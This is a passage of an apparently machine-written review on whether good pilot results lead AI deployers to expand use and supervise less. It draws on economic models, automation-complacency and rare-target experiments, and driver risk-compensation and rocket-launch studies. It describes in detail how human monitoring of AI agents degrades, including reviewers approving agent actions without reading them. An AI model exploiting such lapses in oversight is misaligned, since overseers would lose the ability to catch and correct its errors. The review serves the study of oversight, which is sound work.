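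Their example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month with a system that fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With low automation, 15% of failures do harm, and the expected loss is $225,000 a month. With high automation, 85% do, and the expected loss is $1.275 million. On these invented figures, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.5% before high automation did no more harm than low automation did at the original 3% rate. In the framework, the automation level that minimises the owner's costs rises as failures become rarer, so a sensible owner would behave as the expansion claim describes.

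The framework assumes that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation. That is a strong assumption, because owners who increase automation often give the system harder work as well. Srivastava and Sah accept that the assumption may not hold and leave testing to others. Separating the first two terms requires counts of both the failures that did harm and those that people caught in time, which public incident databases don't provide. The most promising test that Srivastava and Sah propose compares cases just above and just below a risk score or transaction size at which human review becomes mandatory.

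### Getting effort from people who work with AI

In the checking model, the supervisor bears the loss from any errors that get through, but in most companies an employee does the checking and the employer can't see how carefully. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) studied what happens when the employee's pay depends on whether the final output is correct. Extra effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so if errors become a fifth as common, the bonus for a correct output must be five times as large to get the same effort. The employer has to pay that bonus on nearly every task, including those the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues proved that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors disappear.

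Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus to people who catch them. Effort then depends on the bonus and the number of planted errors, not on the AI's reliability. This works only if employees can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Employers also get no more checking than they want to pay for, and by the earlier argument, even an employer who bears the whole loss will want less checking of a more reliable system.

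Employers who foresee the problem may hold back. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article on related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, lists three responses that can be rational: delaying adoption, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. It suggests the cost of oversight helps explain why many AI deployments stall after early success. Such stalls would count against the expansion claim, but the article doesn't say how common they are.

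*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about work that people and AI share. In the paper's model, an AI finds a good project with probability E, and a worker finds one with probability e, which depends on the worker's effort. The better the AI, the less often the worker's effort makes a difference, so effort falls as E rises. Effort is generally even lower when the AI has the final say.

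In a simple version where the AI has the final say, the worker chooses e = 1 − E. If the worker's choices suit the owner as well as the AI's do, the chance that one of them finds a good project is E + (1 − E)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 91% with one that succeeds 90% of the time. As in the checking model, a middling system does worst, and in this version only a perfect AI does as well as having no AI. An owner might therefore choose a less reliable AI, or even one whose suggestions the worker dislikes, to keep the worker trying.

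But the model leaves out damage. If neither the worker nor the AI finds a good project, the owner does nothing. So the model fits missed opportunities, and perhaps missed diagnoses, better than it fits an agent that deletes someone's e-mail. A good test would separately vary the AI's quality and who has the final say, and measure how hard people work in each case.

Less practice may also make people worse at checking, even if they try just as hard. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), workers learn from cases where the AI fails and forget when they leave the work to it. The share of work they must stay engaged in to keep their skills is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn and γ is how fast they forget. If engaging in half the work is enough at one failure rate, they must engage in 91% of it when failures become a tenth as common. The paper still finds the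 effect, though weaker, if workers also learn something from checking correct outputs. Employers could test for this effect by regularly measuring how well their staff do without the AI.

### Calm markets and thin buffers

Well-informed people can also make a whole system fragile. *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2014) describes an economy in which specialists borrow to buy productive assets and keep some of their own wealth as a buffer. If losses use up too much of the buffer, specialists have to sell assets to people who manage them less well. The sales push down prices, which shrinks other specialists' buffers and forces more sales. When ordinary shocks become smaller, specialists pay themselves more, keep thinner buffers and rely more on debt. Crises therefore persist even when the underlying risk is very low, a result Brunnermeier and Sannikov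 call the *volatility paradox*.

In their main example, reducing the size of ordinary shocks from 10% to 1% cuts the share of time in which specialists have had to sell some of their assets from 14% to about 3%. A further reduction to 0.1% hardly changes that share. With 0.1% shocks, the expected time from normal conditions to the next such episode is only about an eighth of what it was with 10% shocks, though the episodes take up much less time overall. Measured by the share of time spent in crisis, the offset is large but incomplete, since making shocks a hundred times smaller reduces that share only by a factor of four or five.

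Nobody in the model underestimates the risk. Each specialist has a good reason to keep a thin buffer, but ignores the damage that its own forced sales would do to the others. An AI deployer's closest equivalent to a buffer is probably spare reviewers and staff who can still do the work by hand. If many companies depended on the same AI model and had all let those staff go, one fault could leave them competing for the few people able to take over. It would be fairly easy to measure whether companies cut such staff as their systems become more reliable, but harder to show that the good record caused the cuts.

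### Competition as another cause of expansion

In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, competition also helps keep buffers thin. When specialists are doing well, they bid up asset prices. This lowers the return on keeping profits in the business, so specialists pay out more of their profits.

Competition could also lead AI deployers to expand use, even without a good pilot. Suppose that a rival's launch doubles the benefit of each extra use to a company, perhaps because customers tend to stay with the first supplier they try. In the exposure model, this increases exposure as much as halving the failure rate would, which is 41% when ε = 0.5. But total expected harm falls by 29% if the failure rate has halved, and rises by 41% if only the competition has changed. Someone who saw only the expansion couldn't tell which had happened. Competition can also encourage caution, since a company loses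 more from an accident if its customers can easily leave.

Comparing similar companies with better and worse pilots, as the first section proposed, could separate the effect of pilot results from that of competition, as long as the companies face the same rivals. Both may matter. If only companies with strong pilots expand, but they do so mainly when a rival launches, then pilot results affect which companies expand and competition affects when they do so.

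## Experiments on people who supervise reliable systems

In the checking model, supervisors check less because they have concluded that more checking isn't worth the effort. Real people may also check less because their attention lapses. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this is almost inevitable for the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, and then ask the person to make sure that the machine is working. But even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for at most about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail, and Bainbridge thought operators would not watch a system closely once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people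 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. The paper is mainly an argument and has no measurements of how a good record affects checking. It also includes an anecdotal counterexample, in which managers at an automated plant had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

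### Watching a system that seldom fails

The first experiments to measure how automation complacency affects performance came a decade after Bainbridge's paper. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging system were much worse than the others at catching its failures.

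Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a version with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The unchanging system caught 14 of them in each block for half of its users and 9 for the other half. The variable system alternated between 14 and 9. Everyone knew that the system was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. After four blocks, people with the variable system were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, and people with an unchanging one were catching far fewer. In the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped working altogether. People used to an unchanging system then improved, but they didn't catch up with the others.

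Whether the unchanging system was good or bad made no significant difference to how complacent participants became. Even those supervising a system that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions became complacent. So a steady record may be enough to make people relax, even if it is poor. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a system when they first meet it, and have no reason to revise that view if the system stays steady.

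This result counts against the per-use claim. If people miss the same share of failures with either system, they miss 3.5 times as many with the worse one, because it fails seven times in each block instead of twice. In the checking model, this would mean that η is zero and every improvement in the system makes each use safer. But each group had only a few people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The better system also still missed one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record in a pilot that a company called successful.

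Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, including a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability went up, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays took more mental effort to check. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation tended to monitor it less well.

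This is good evidence for the checking part of the expansion claim, since people checked a more reliable system less well. The effect of experience matters even more for a pilot, because it suggests that checking gets worse over time even if the system stays the same.

The complacency may depend on having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability, when watching for malfunctions was their only task. That seems to conflict with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, though malfunctions were far more frequent in the experiment than in most real plants. An employee who reviews an AI system's output between other duties is probably more like the participants who also had to fly the plane.

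### Why people miss rare errors

A reliable system also makes errors harder to catch simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. After a long run of pictures without a target, they gave up each search sooner.

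In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of common tools and 31% of rare ones. With corrections, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of under three.

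Radiologists showed something similar. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 specialists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases contained cancer. Each test case went to one radiologist, and together the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the 14 later read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

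Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But people would probably try harder with what they believe are real patients, so motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in misses. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

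How many targets people miss depends on both the share they miss and how common the targets are, so the last column of the table multiplies the two. Both figures matter when these experiments are cited as a warning about reliable systems, as they often are.

| Task | Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage-like images | 50% | 7% | 35 |
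| | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Tools, no corrections | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| | 2% | 31% | 6 |
| Tools, corrections allowed | 50% | 4% | 20 |
| | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% | 60 |
| | about 1% | 30% | 3 |

In every case, far fewer targets got through when they were rare. In the baggage experiment, people who kept missing only 7% would have let through 0.7 targets per 1,000 images instead of 3, so the offset was only about 7%. The harm from inattention is also limited, because reviewers who start by missing 7% of errors can at worst miss all of them, about 14 times as many. If errors become 15 times rarer, fewer will get through even if the reviewers stop looking.

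Very rare errors may be different. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. The detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If these cut-offs were the typical frequencies, players would miss the more common item 0.8 times per 1,000 bags and the rarer one 1.1 times. The drop in attention would then slightly more than cancel the drop in frequency, making the offset more than 100%. This is a rough calculation, since many items were rarer or more common than the cut-offs, and the rarest ones may have been harder to recognise.

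The game matches the worry about AI more closely than the other experiments do. Its players kept finding common items while overlooking rare ones, and Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks they gave less priority to items that seldom appeared. People who review an AI system's work could similarly become good at catching its usual mistakes but overlook a kind they have never seen, which may do the most damage.

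A low error rate also does more harm if it is temporary. If a pilot covers only easy tasks, reviewers get used to seeing few errors. When harder tasks make errors common again, those reviewers may miss 30% of them instead of 7% until they readjust. That may take a while, since people in the flight simulator hadn't fully recovered 20 minutes after the automation stopped working.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Letting people correct themselves helps only if they noticed the error. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that adding test cases with known targets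 also helps, but the benefit depends on how often the test cases contain the same kind of target.

### What people learn when nothing goes wrong

The participants in the experiments described so far supervised systems badly. Other experiments have studied how people choose between a safe option and a risky one when they can rely only on their own experience.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read these odds, 36% took the gamble. Other students weren't shown the odds but could sample outcomes from each option by pressing two buttons as many times as they liked, and 72% of them took the gamble.

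Much of this difference probably comes from small samples, as with short pilots. The students typically drew about 15 samples, or seven or eight from each button. A 10% risk has a 43% to 48% chance of not showing up in that many draws. If everyone who saw no loss took the gamble, and the rest took it as often as the students who knew the odds, between 64% and 67% would have gambled, which is not far from the actual 72%. The students needn't have reasoned badly, because many would have stopped before seeing a loss and had no way of knowing they had missed one.

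*The Effect of Experience on Using a Safety Device* (Yechiam, Erev and Barron, 2006) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. It surveyed Israelis who owned car radios with a front panel they could remove to deter thieves. Owners had been keen to buy this feature and mostly used it in the first few weeks, but they were much less likely to use it a year later. Removing the panel is a small nuisance every time and almost never makes a difference. Approving each of an AI agent's actions is a similar nuisance. However, the survey can't show whether owners removed the panel less often because of what they had learned from experience or because of laziness, and some may have sensibly concluded that their street was safe.

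People also take comfort from a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the manager of the lucky mission much like the manager of the successful one, and better than the manager of the failed one. In a related task about driving a rover on Mars, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who didn't.

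The near-miss result is more troubling than the students' gamble because more information made people less careful. People who read about a near miss had evidence of exactly how things could go wrong, while the students hadn't seen the bad outcome. If a company counts tasks where luck prevented the damage as successes, its pilot record will look better than it should, and people who read it may become bolder because of events that should worry them. However, the experiments used invented missions, so participants didn't risk losing a real spacecraft.

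### People working with AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) comes closest to testing the per-use claim with AI. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, with help from randomly assigned algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each application and followed its recommendations more readily. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse algorithm.

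In the visual-search experiments, people became less careful but let fewer errors through. In this study, the loss of effort outweighed the better advice, so the offset was above 100%. One likely reason is that the difference between the two algorithms was much smaller than the difference between having targets in 50% of pictures and in 1%, so a modest fall in effort was enough to cancel the gain. This fits the checking model, where a small improvement can also let more errors through. The study is good evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but weak evidence that this would still be true of a system that hardly ever fails.

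The experiment also varied the quality of the algorithm, and 44 applications are too few to show the effect of months of good results. Recruiters could also judge an application for themselves, which is easier than checking a long chain of actions by an agent.

Experiments with language-model agents are starting to appear, but few deal with track records. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit-card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Involving people helped in some circumstances, but plans that were plausible but wrong easily misled them. People can therefore miss an agent's errors even before it has built up a good record, so complacency is not necessarily the reason when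 a reviewer approves something harmful.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give people the same agent after either a clean or a patchy run of tasks and count how many of the same errors each group catches. For now, the case that good track records weaken supervision of language-model agents rests mostly on experiments in simulated cockpits and on what users do in practice, such as letting coding agents act without approval.

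### When people see an algorithm fail

A different line of research found that people are too quick to give up on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to how accurate the chosen forecasts were. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. This was true even of people who had seen it beat a human.

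This finding is compatible with the worry about complacency. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a model that visibly made mistakes, as any forecaster does, whereas a pilot in which a rare failure doesn't occur gives people no such failure to react to. If users overreact to the failures they see, they may drop systems with slightly unlucky pilots and keep those with lucky ones, which would strengthen the selection effect described earlier.

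The result counts more clearly against the net-harm claim. Participants who had seen the model err switched to a human forecaster who made larger errors, so their worse impression of the model led to worse outcomes. A company that drops an AI system after a bad pilot may likewise go back to staff who make more mistakes. This argument applies to ordinary errors, such as an inaccurate forecast, but not to rare catastrophic ones.

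Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. People seem to start out fairly trusting of algorithms, rather than generally averse to them, and to lose faith when they see mistakes, unless they feel they have some control.

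People sometimes keep relying on automation even after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews 1996 experiments by Victor Riley in which students sorted letters from numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automatic system. The share of students who used the system didn't fall after it failed. In a similar experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

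Perhaps busy people keep using an unreliable aid because dropping it means more work. In Riley's experiment, 35% of the students used the automation under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. In Dietvorst's experiments, neither choice of forecaster took extra effort. Someone who depends on an AI agent to get through the day's work is more like the pilots, so it would be unwise to rely on algorithm aversion to keep people from expanding its use too far. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists both excessive reliance and aversion after a single visible failure among the risks of working with AI, but how common each is among people who supervise agents is unknown.

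### From individuals to deployers

The experiments provide strong evidence that reliable systems can weaken individual checking, because researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and measured what they caught. They provide weaker evidence that this makes each use more dangerous, since the recruiters' decisions got worse but people looking for rare targets missed fewer of them. On present evidence, an increase in danger per use is most plausible when a system improves only a little, when its record makes it look safer than it is, or when its remaining failures are of a kind reviewers have never seen.

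Higher stakes might make people more careful than they were in the flight simulator, where a malfunction that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that motivation makes people miss fewer rare targets. But the radiologists missed 30% of cancers when they believed they were reading real patients' mammograms, so high stakes don't remove the problem.

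The short length of these experiments is harder to allow for. The flight-simulator sessions added up to two hours, but an employee may supervise the same system for years. Monitoring got worse with experience in Bailey and Scerbo's studies, so short experiments may understate the effect. But a long enough period will probably include a few failures that make people more alert. Field trials of driver assistance can follow people for longer.

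Laboratory experiments provide the least evidence about decisions to expand a system's use. Participants could pay less attention, but they couldn't give the system a hundred times as many tasks, move it to harder work or dismiss other reviewers. Companies make those decisions through budgets, committees and safety staff, any of which could restrain an overconfident manager or push a cautious one to expand. Companies can also measure how many errors their reviewers miss and assign more reviewers, which participants watching four gauges alone couldn't do.

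## Studies of drivers given safer cars

Drivers have lived with safety improvements for much longer than laboratory participants have, and they risk their own lives. For half a century, researchers have tried to measure how much drivers offset the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks.

### The car safety rules of the 1960s

The rules Peltzman studied covered seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used earlier death rates, along with economic and other variables, to project how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many died with them. His figures suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being killed, as his theory predicted.

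Peltzman needed a projection because driving was already getting safer. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) puts the average fall in the US death rate at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. The 20% benefit Peltzman was looking for equals only about six years of that decline, so his result depends heavily on the projected trend. If the trend was wrong by one percentage point a year, the error after six years would be about a third as large as that benefit.

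*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* argued that Peltzman had combined death rates that he should have kept separate. For example, motorcyclists count as people outside cars, so an increase in motorcycling can raise deaths outside cars however carefully car drivers behave. When Peltzman's model was adjusted to account for motorcycles and exclude some misleading variables, it indicated that the safety rules had reduced deaths.

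*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes instead of national totals. After adjustment for vehicle type and age, cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, contrary to Peltzman's theory. The study estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives in total.

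### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data from 1983 to 1997. If more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die when more drivers wear seat belts, drivers have probably become less careful.

Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. They argue that politics, rather than a rise in deaths, mostly determined when each state passed its law. A simple comparison between places would have supported Peltzman, since those with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but people may buckle up more where driving is dangerous.

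In this comparison, higher belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

The lack of a significant effect does not rule out some compensation. In the less reassuring of their two main models, that increase in belt use would save about 3,000 people inside cars each year and, at the best estimate, kill roughly 400 more people outside them. The upper end of the 95% range is about 1,200 more deaths, which would cancel about 40% of the saving. So the data are compatible with a moderate offset but not with the complete one that Peltzman found.

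One of Cohen and Einav's results does point towards compensation. In one version of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars were about 9% higher in states where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. They couldn't explain the difference, and it disappeared in another version. Even if careless driving caused the whole difference, such laws would prevent several times as many deaths as they caused.

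The government had expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives. Cohen and Einav attribute the shortfall to the way the government measured belt use. Cautious people are also more likely to obey a belt law, so the most dangerous drivers may be the last to benefit. A safety measure can therefore fall short of engineers' predictions even if nobody changes how they drive.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) reproduced the main result and added 22 years of data. The updated estimate is that laws with the stronger kind of enforcement reduce deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications.

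Researchers have also observed how people drive. Seat-belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77% when the province enforced a belt law. *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared speeds, following distances, left turns and stopping at amber lights there with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. By contrast, *Seat-Belt Wearing and Driving Behavior* (Janssen, 1994) found that people drove faster and less carefully when belted.

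### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes give drivers a more direct reason than seat belts do to go faster or follow more closely. A seat belt helps only in a crash, while anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car stays steerable and usually stops sooner.

*Target Risk* (Wilde, 1994) describes the best-known study, in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and recorded accidents for three years. The company's cabs had 747 accidents, and the cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hidden sensors recorded very hard braking more often in these cabs. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers why reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less well and had more near-conflicts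 with other traffic.

The offset was therefore about 100% for crashes, but it is less clear whether it was for harm. Leonard Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), reads the Munich study as showing a net reduction in harm, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. Wilde says that severity was the same in both groups. Even if Wilde is right, the study supports the per-use claim only weakly, because the brakes made the cabs no safer but not clearly more dangerous.

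Evans, who worked at General Motors, also compared seven of its models that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 but had them as standard in 1992. Using police reports from five states, he checked whether particular kinds of crash became more or less common relative to others.

| Kind of crash | Change in relative risk with anti-lock brakes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet road | −10% | 3 points |
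| Hitting a pedestrian | −22% | 11 points |
| Rolling over | +39% | 16 points |
| Hitting the car in front, wet road | −32% | 8 points |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | +30% | 14 points |

The last two rows show how a safety gain can shrink without anyone taking more risks. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room, so the brakes probably turned some front-end collisions into rear-end ones. Evans's method can't measure the total effect, because it uses only crashes and compares one kind with another. Maheshri and Winston object more broadly that police reports leave out the drivers who avoided a crash, so the reports can't show how a safety feature changes the chance of having one.

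Ordinary drivers seem to have responded less than the taxi drivers. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) compared the speeds of cars with and without anti-lock brakes on four Ohio highways, measuring speeds from bridges and using number plates to identify which cars had the brakes. Cars with them went slightly faster at every site, but the difference was never statistically significant. This is good evidence against a large effect on highway speed, but it can't rule out closer following or faster cornering, which the study didn't measure.

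Many drivers didn't know enough about anti-lock brakes to compensate for them. In a national survey described by Mazzae and colleagues, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had them. Among those who drove a car that did, 65% had received no instruction in the brakes' benefits before using it. In an earlier test-track experiment, people with anti-lock brakes drove faster if they had practised braking hard with them for half an hour, but not significantly faster if they had only heard an explanation.

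Some drivers may also have gotten no benefit from anti-lock brakes. Accidents rose among women and older men who drove cars with them, and TRL, a British transport research laboratory, suggests that younger men may be better able to use them. In one American test on dry pavement, researchers pushed a polystyrene car into drivers' paths, and 69% of the drivers didn't brake hard enough to activate the system or lock the wheels. So disappointing crash figures alone don't show that people took more risks.

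### When drivers compensate

In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, and found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Racing is a good place to detect this behavior because officials record every race in detail. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, because prize money gives racing drivers an unusually strong reason to respond to safer cars by driving faster.

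Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) gives four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the safety measure, it must affect them, they must have a reason to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. The Munich taxi drivers probably met all four, since they knew their cabs well and could save time by driving harder. Someone who doesn't know that a car has anti-lock brakes does not meet the first condition.

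The conditions may also explain why the estimates vary so much. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2006 study they co-wrote, which found that riskier driving had apparently offset the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. The first people to buy cars with these features were probably more aware of them than people who got them as standard years later. Across the many kinds of safety measure studied, compensation has generally cancelled less than half of the direct benefit.

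### Cars that do some of the driving

Lane-centring systems make driving more like supervising an AI agent. The car steers itself within its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks and filmed them to see how their behaviour changed as they got used to driving automation. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) reports the results. Ten of the volunteers had a Volvo with lane centring, and after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel while using it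 as when they drove manually.

The car stayed the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that experience of a system working well leads people to supervise it less. It fits the laboratory finding that monitoring gets worse with experience. But ten drivers is a small group, and Maheshri and Winston warn that people may change their behaviour when they are being filmed. If the volunteers were more careful at first because of the cameras and then forgot about them, some of the decline was not due to trust in the car.

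In a later month-long trial by the institute, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot learned to fit other activities around the car's reminders to pay attention. They triggered fewer of the more urgent warnings as they gained experience, which looks like an improvement if only the warnings are counted. An employee who has to approve an AI agent's actions could similarly learn to click at the right moments without reading the requests.

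Less attention hasn't clearly led to more crashes. In 2024, the institute reported no convincing evidence, in data on Nissan and BMW cars, that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. Maheshri and Winston are more positive, citing their 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology can reduce accidents and deaths. Both could be right if most of the benefit comes from features that act only in an emergency.

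Drivers checked less in these studies, which supports the part of the expansion claim about checking. The results don't establish the per-use claim, because a car that steers well may make up for a less attentive driver. Finding out whether the balance between better steering and reduced attention changes as drivers get used to a system would require comparing crash rates per mile, on similar roads, between new and experienced users of that system.

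### Cushioned failures and hidden ones

A seat belt makes crashes less harmful, so a driver who responds by speeding up gives up part of a real safety gain. Good pilot results don't make an AI system fail less often or make its failures less damaging. If the owner responds by checking less, more errors get through, with no safety gain to offset them. Checking less may still be sensible if the owner was checking too much before, but the benefit is time saved, not fewer errors.

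Seat belts and lane-centring systems also differ in what drivers learn from experience. A belted driver who goes too fast will probably have some frightening moments before a serious crash. Someone who looks away while the car steers itself will usually look back and find that nothing has happened, and may look away for longer next time. An AI pilot project in which a rare failure never occurs is much more like looking away without consequence, so the lane-centring trials are a better guide to it than the seat-belt studies. The pilot project also seems to meet all of Hedlund's conditions, since the owner knows the results, wants to save staff time and is usually free to reduce checking.

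The seat-belt evidence applies better to measures that limit the damage an AI system can do, such as a cap on the payments an agent can make or backups that let people restore what it deletes. Owners will probably give the system more freedom once these measures are in place, but if they behave like drivers, most of the safety benefit will remain. The main reason to doubt this is that an owner can give an AI system a hundred times as much work within a few months, while the hours in a day limit how much more a driver can use a safer car.

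## Records of organisations after success and near misses

If a run of success has made a whole organisation less careful, its budgets, committees and safety staff will do little to restrain an overconfident manager. Researchers have looked for this loss of care mainly in industries where failures do serious damage and are hard to hide.

### Rocket launches

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, a field where success and failure are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. They gave older experience less weight to allow for forgetting.

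Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. Madsen and Desai estimated that organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. They found little significant learning from success, though they thought it might occur in other industries (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

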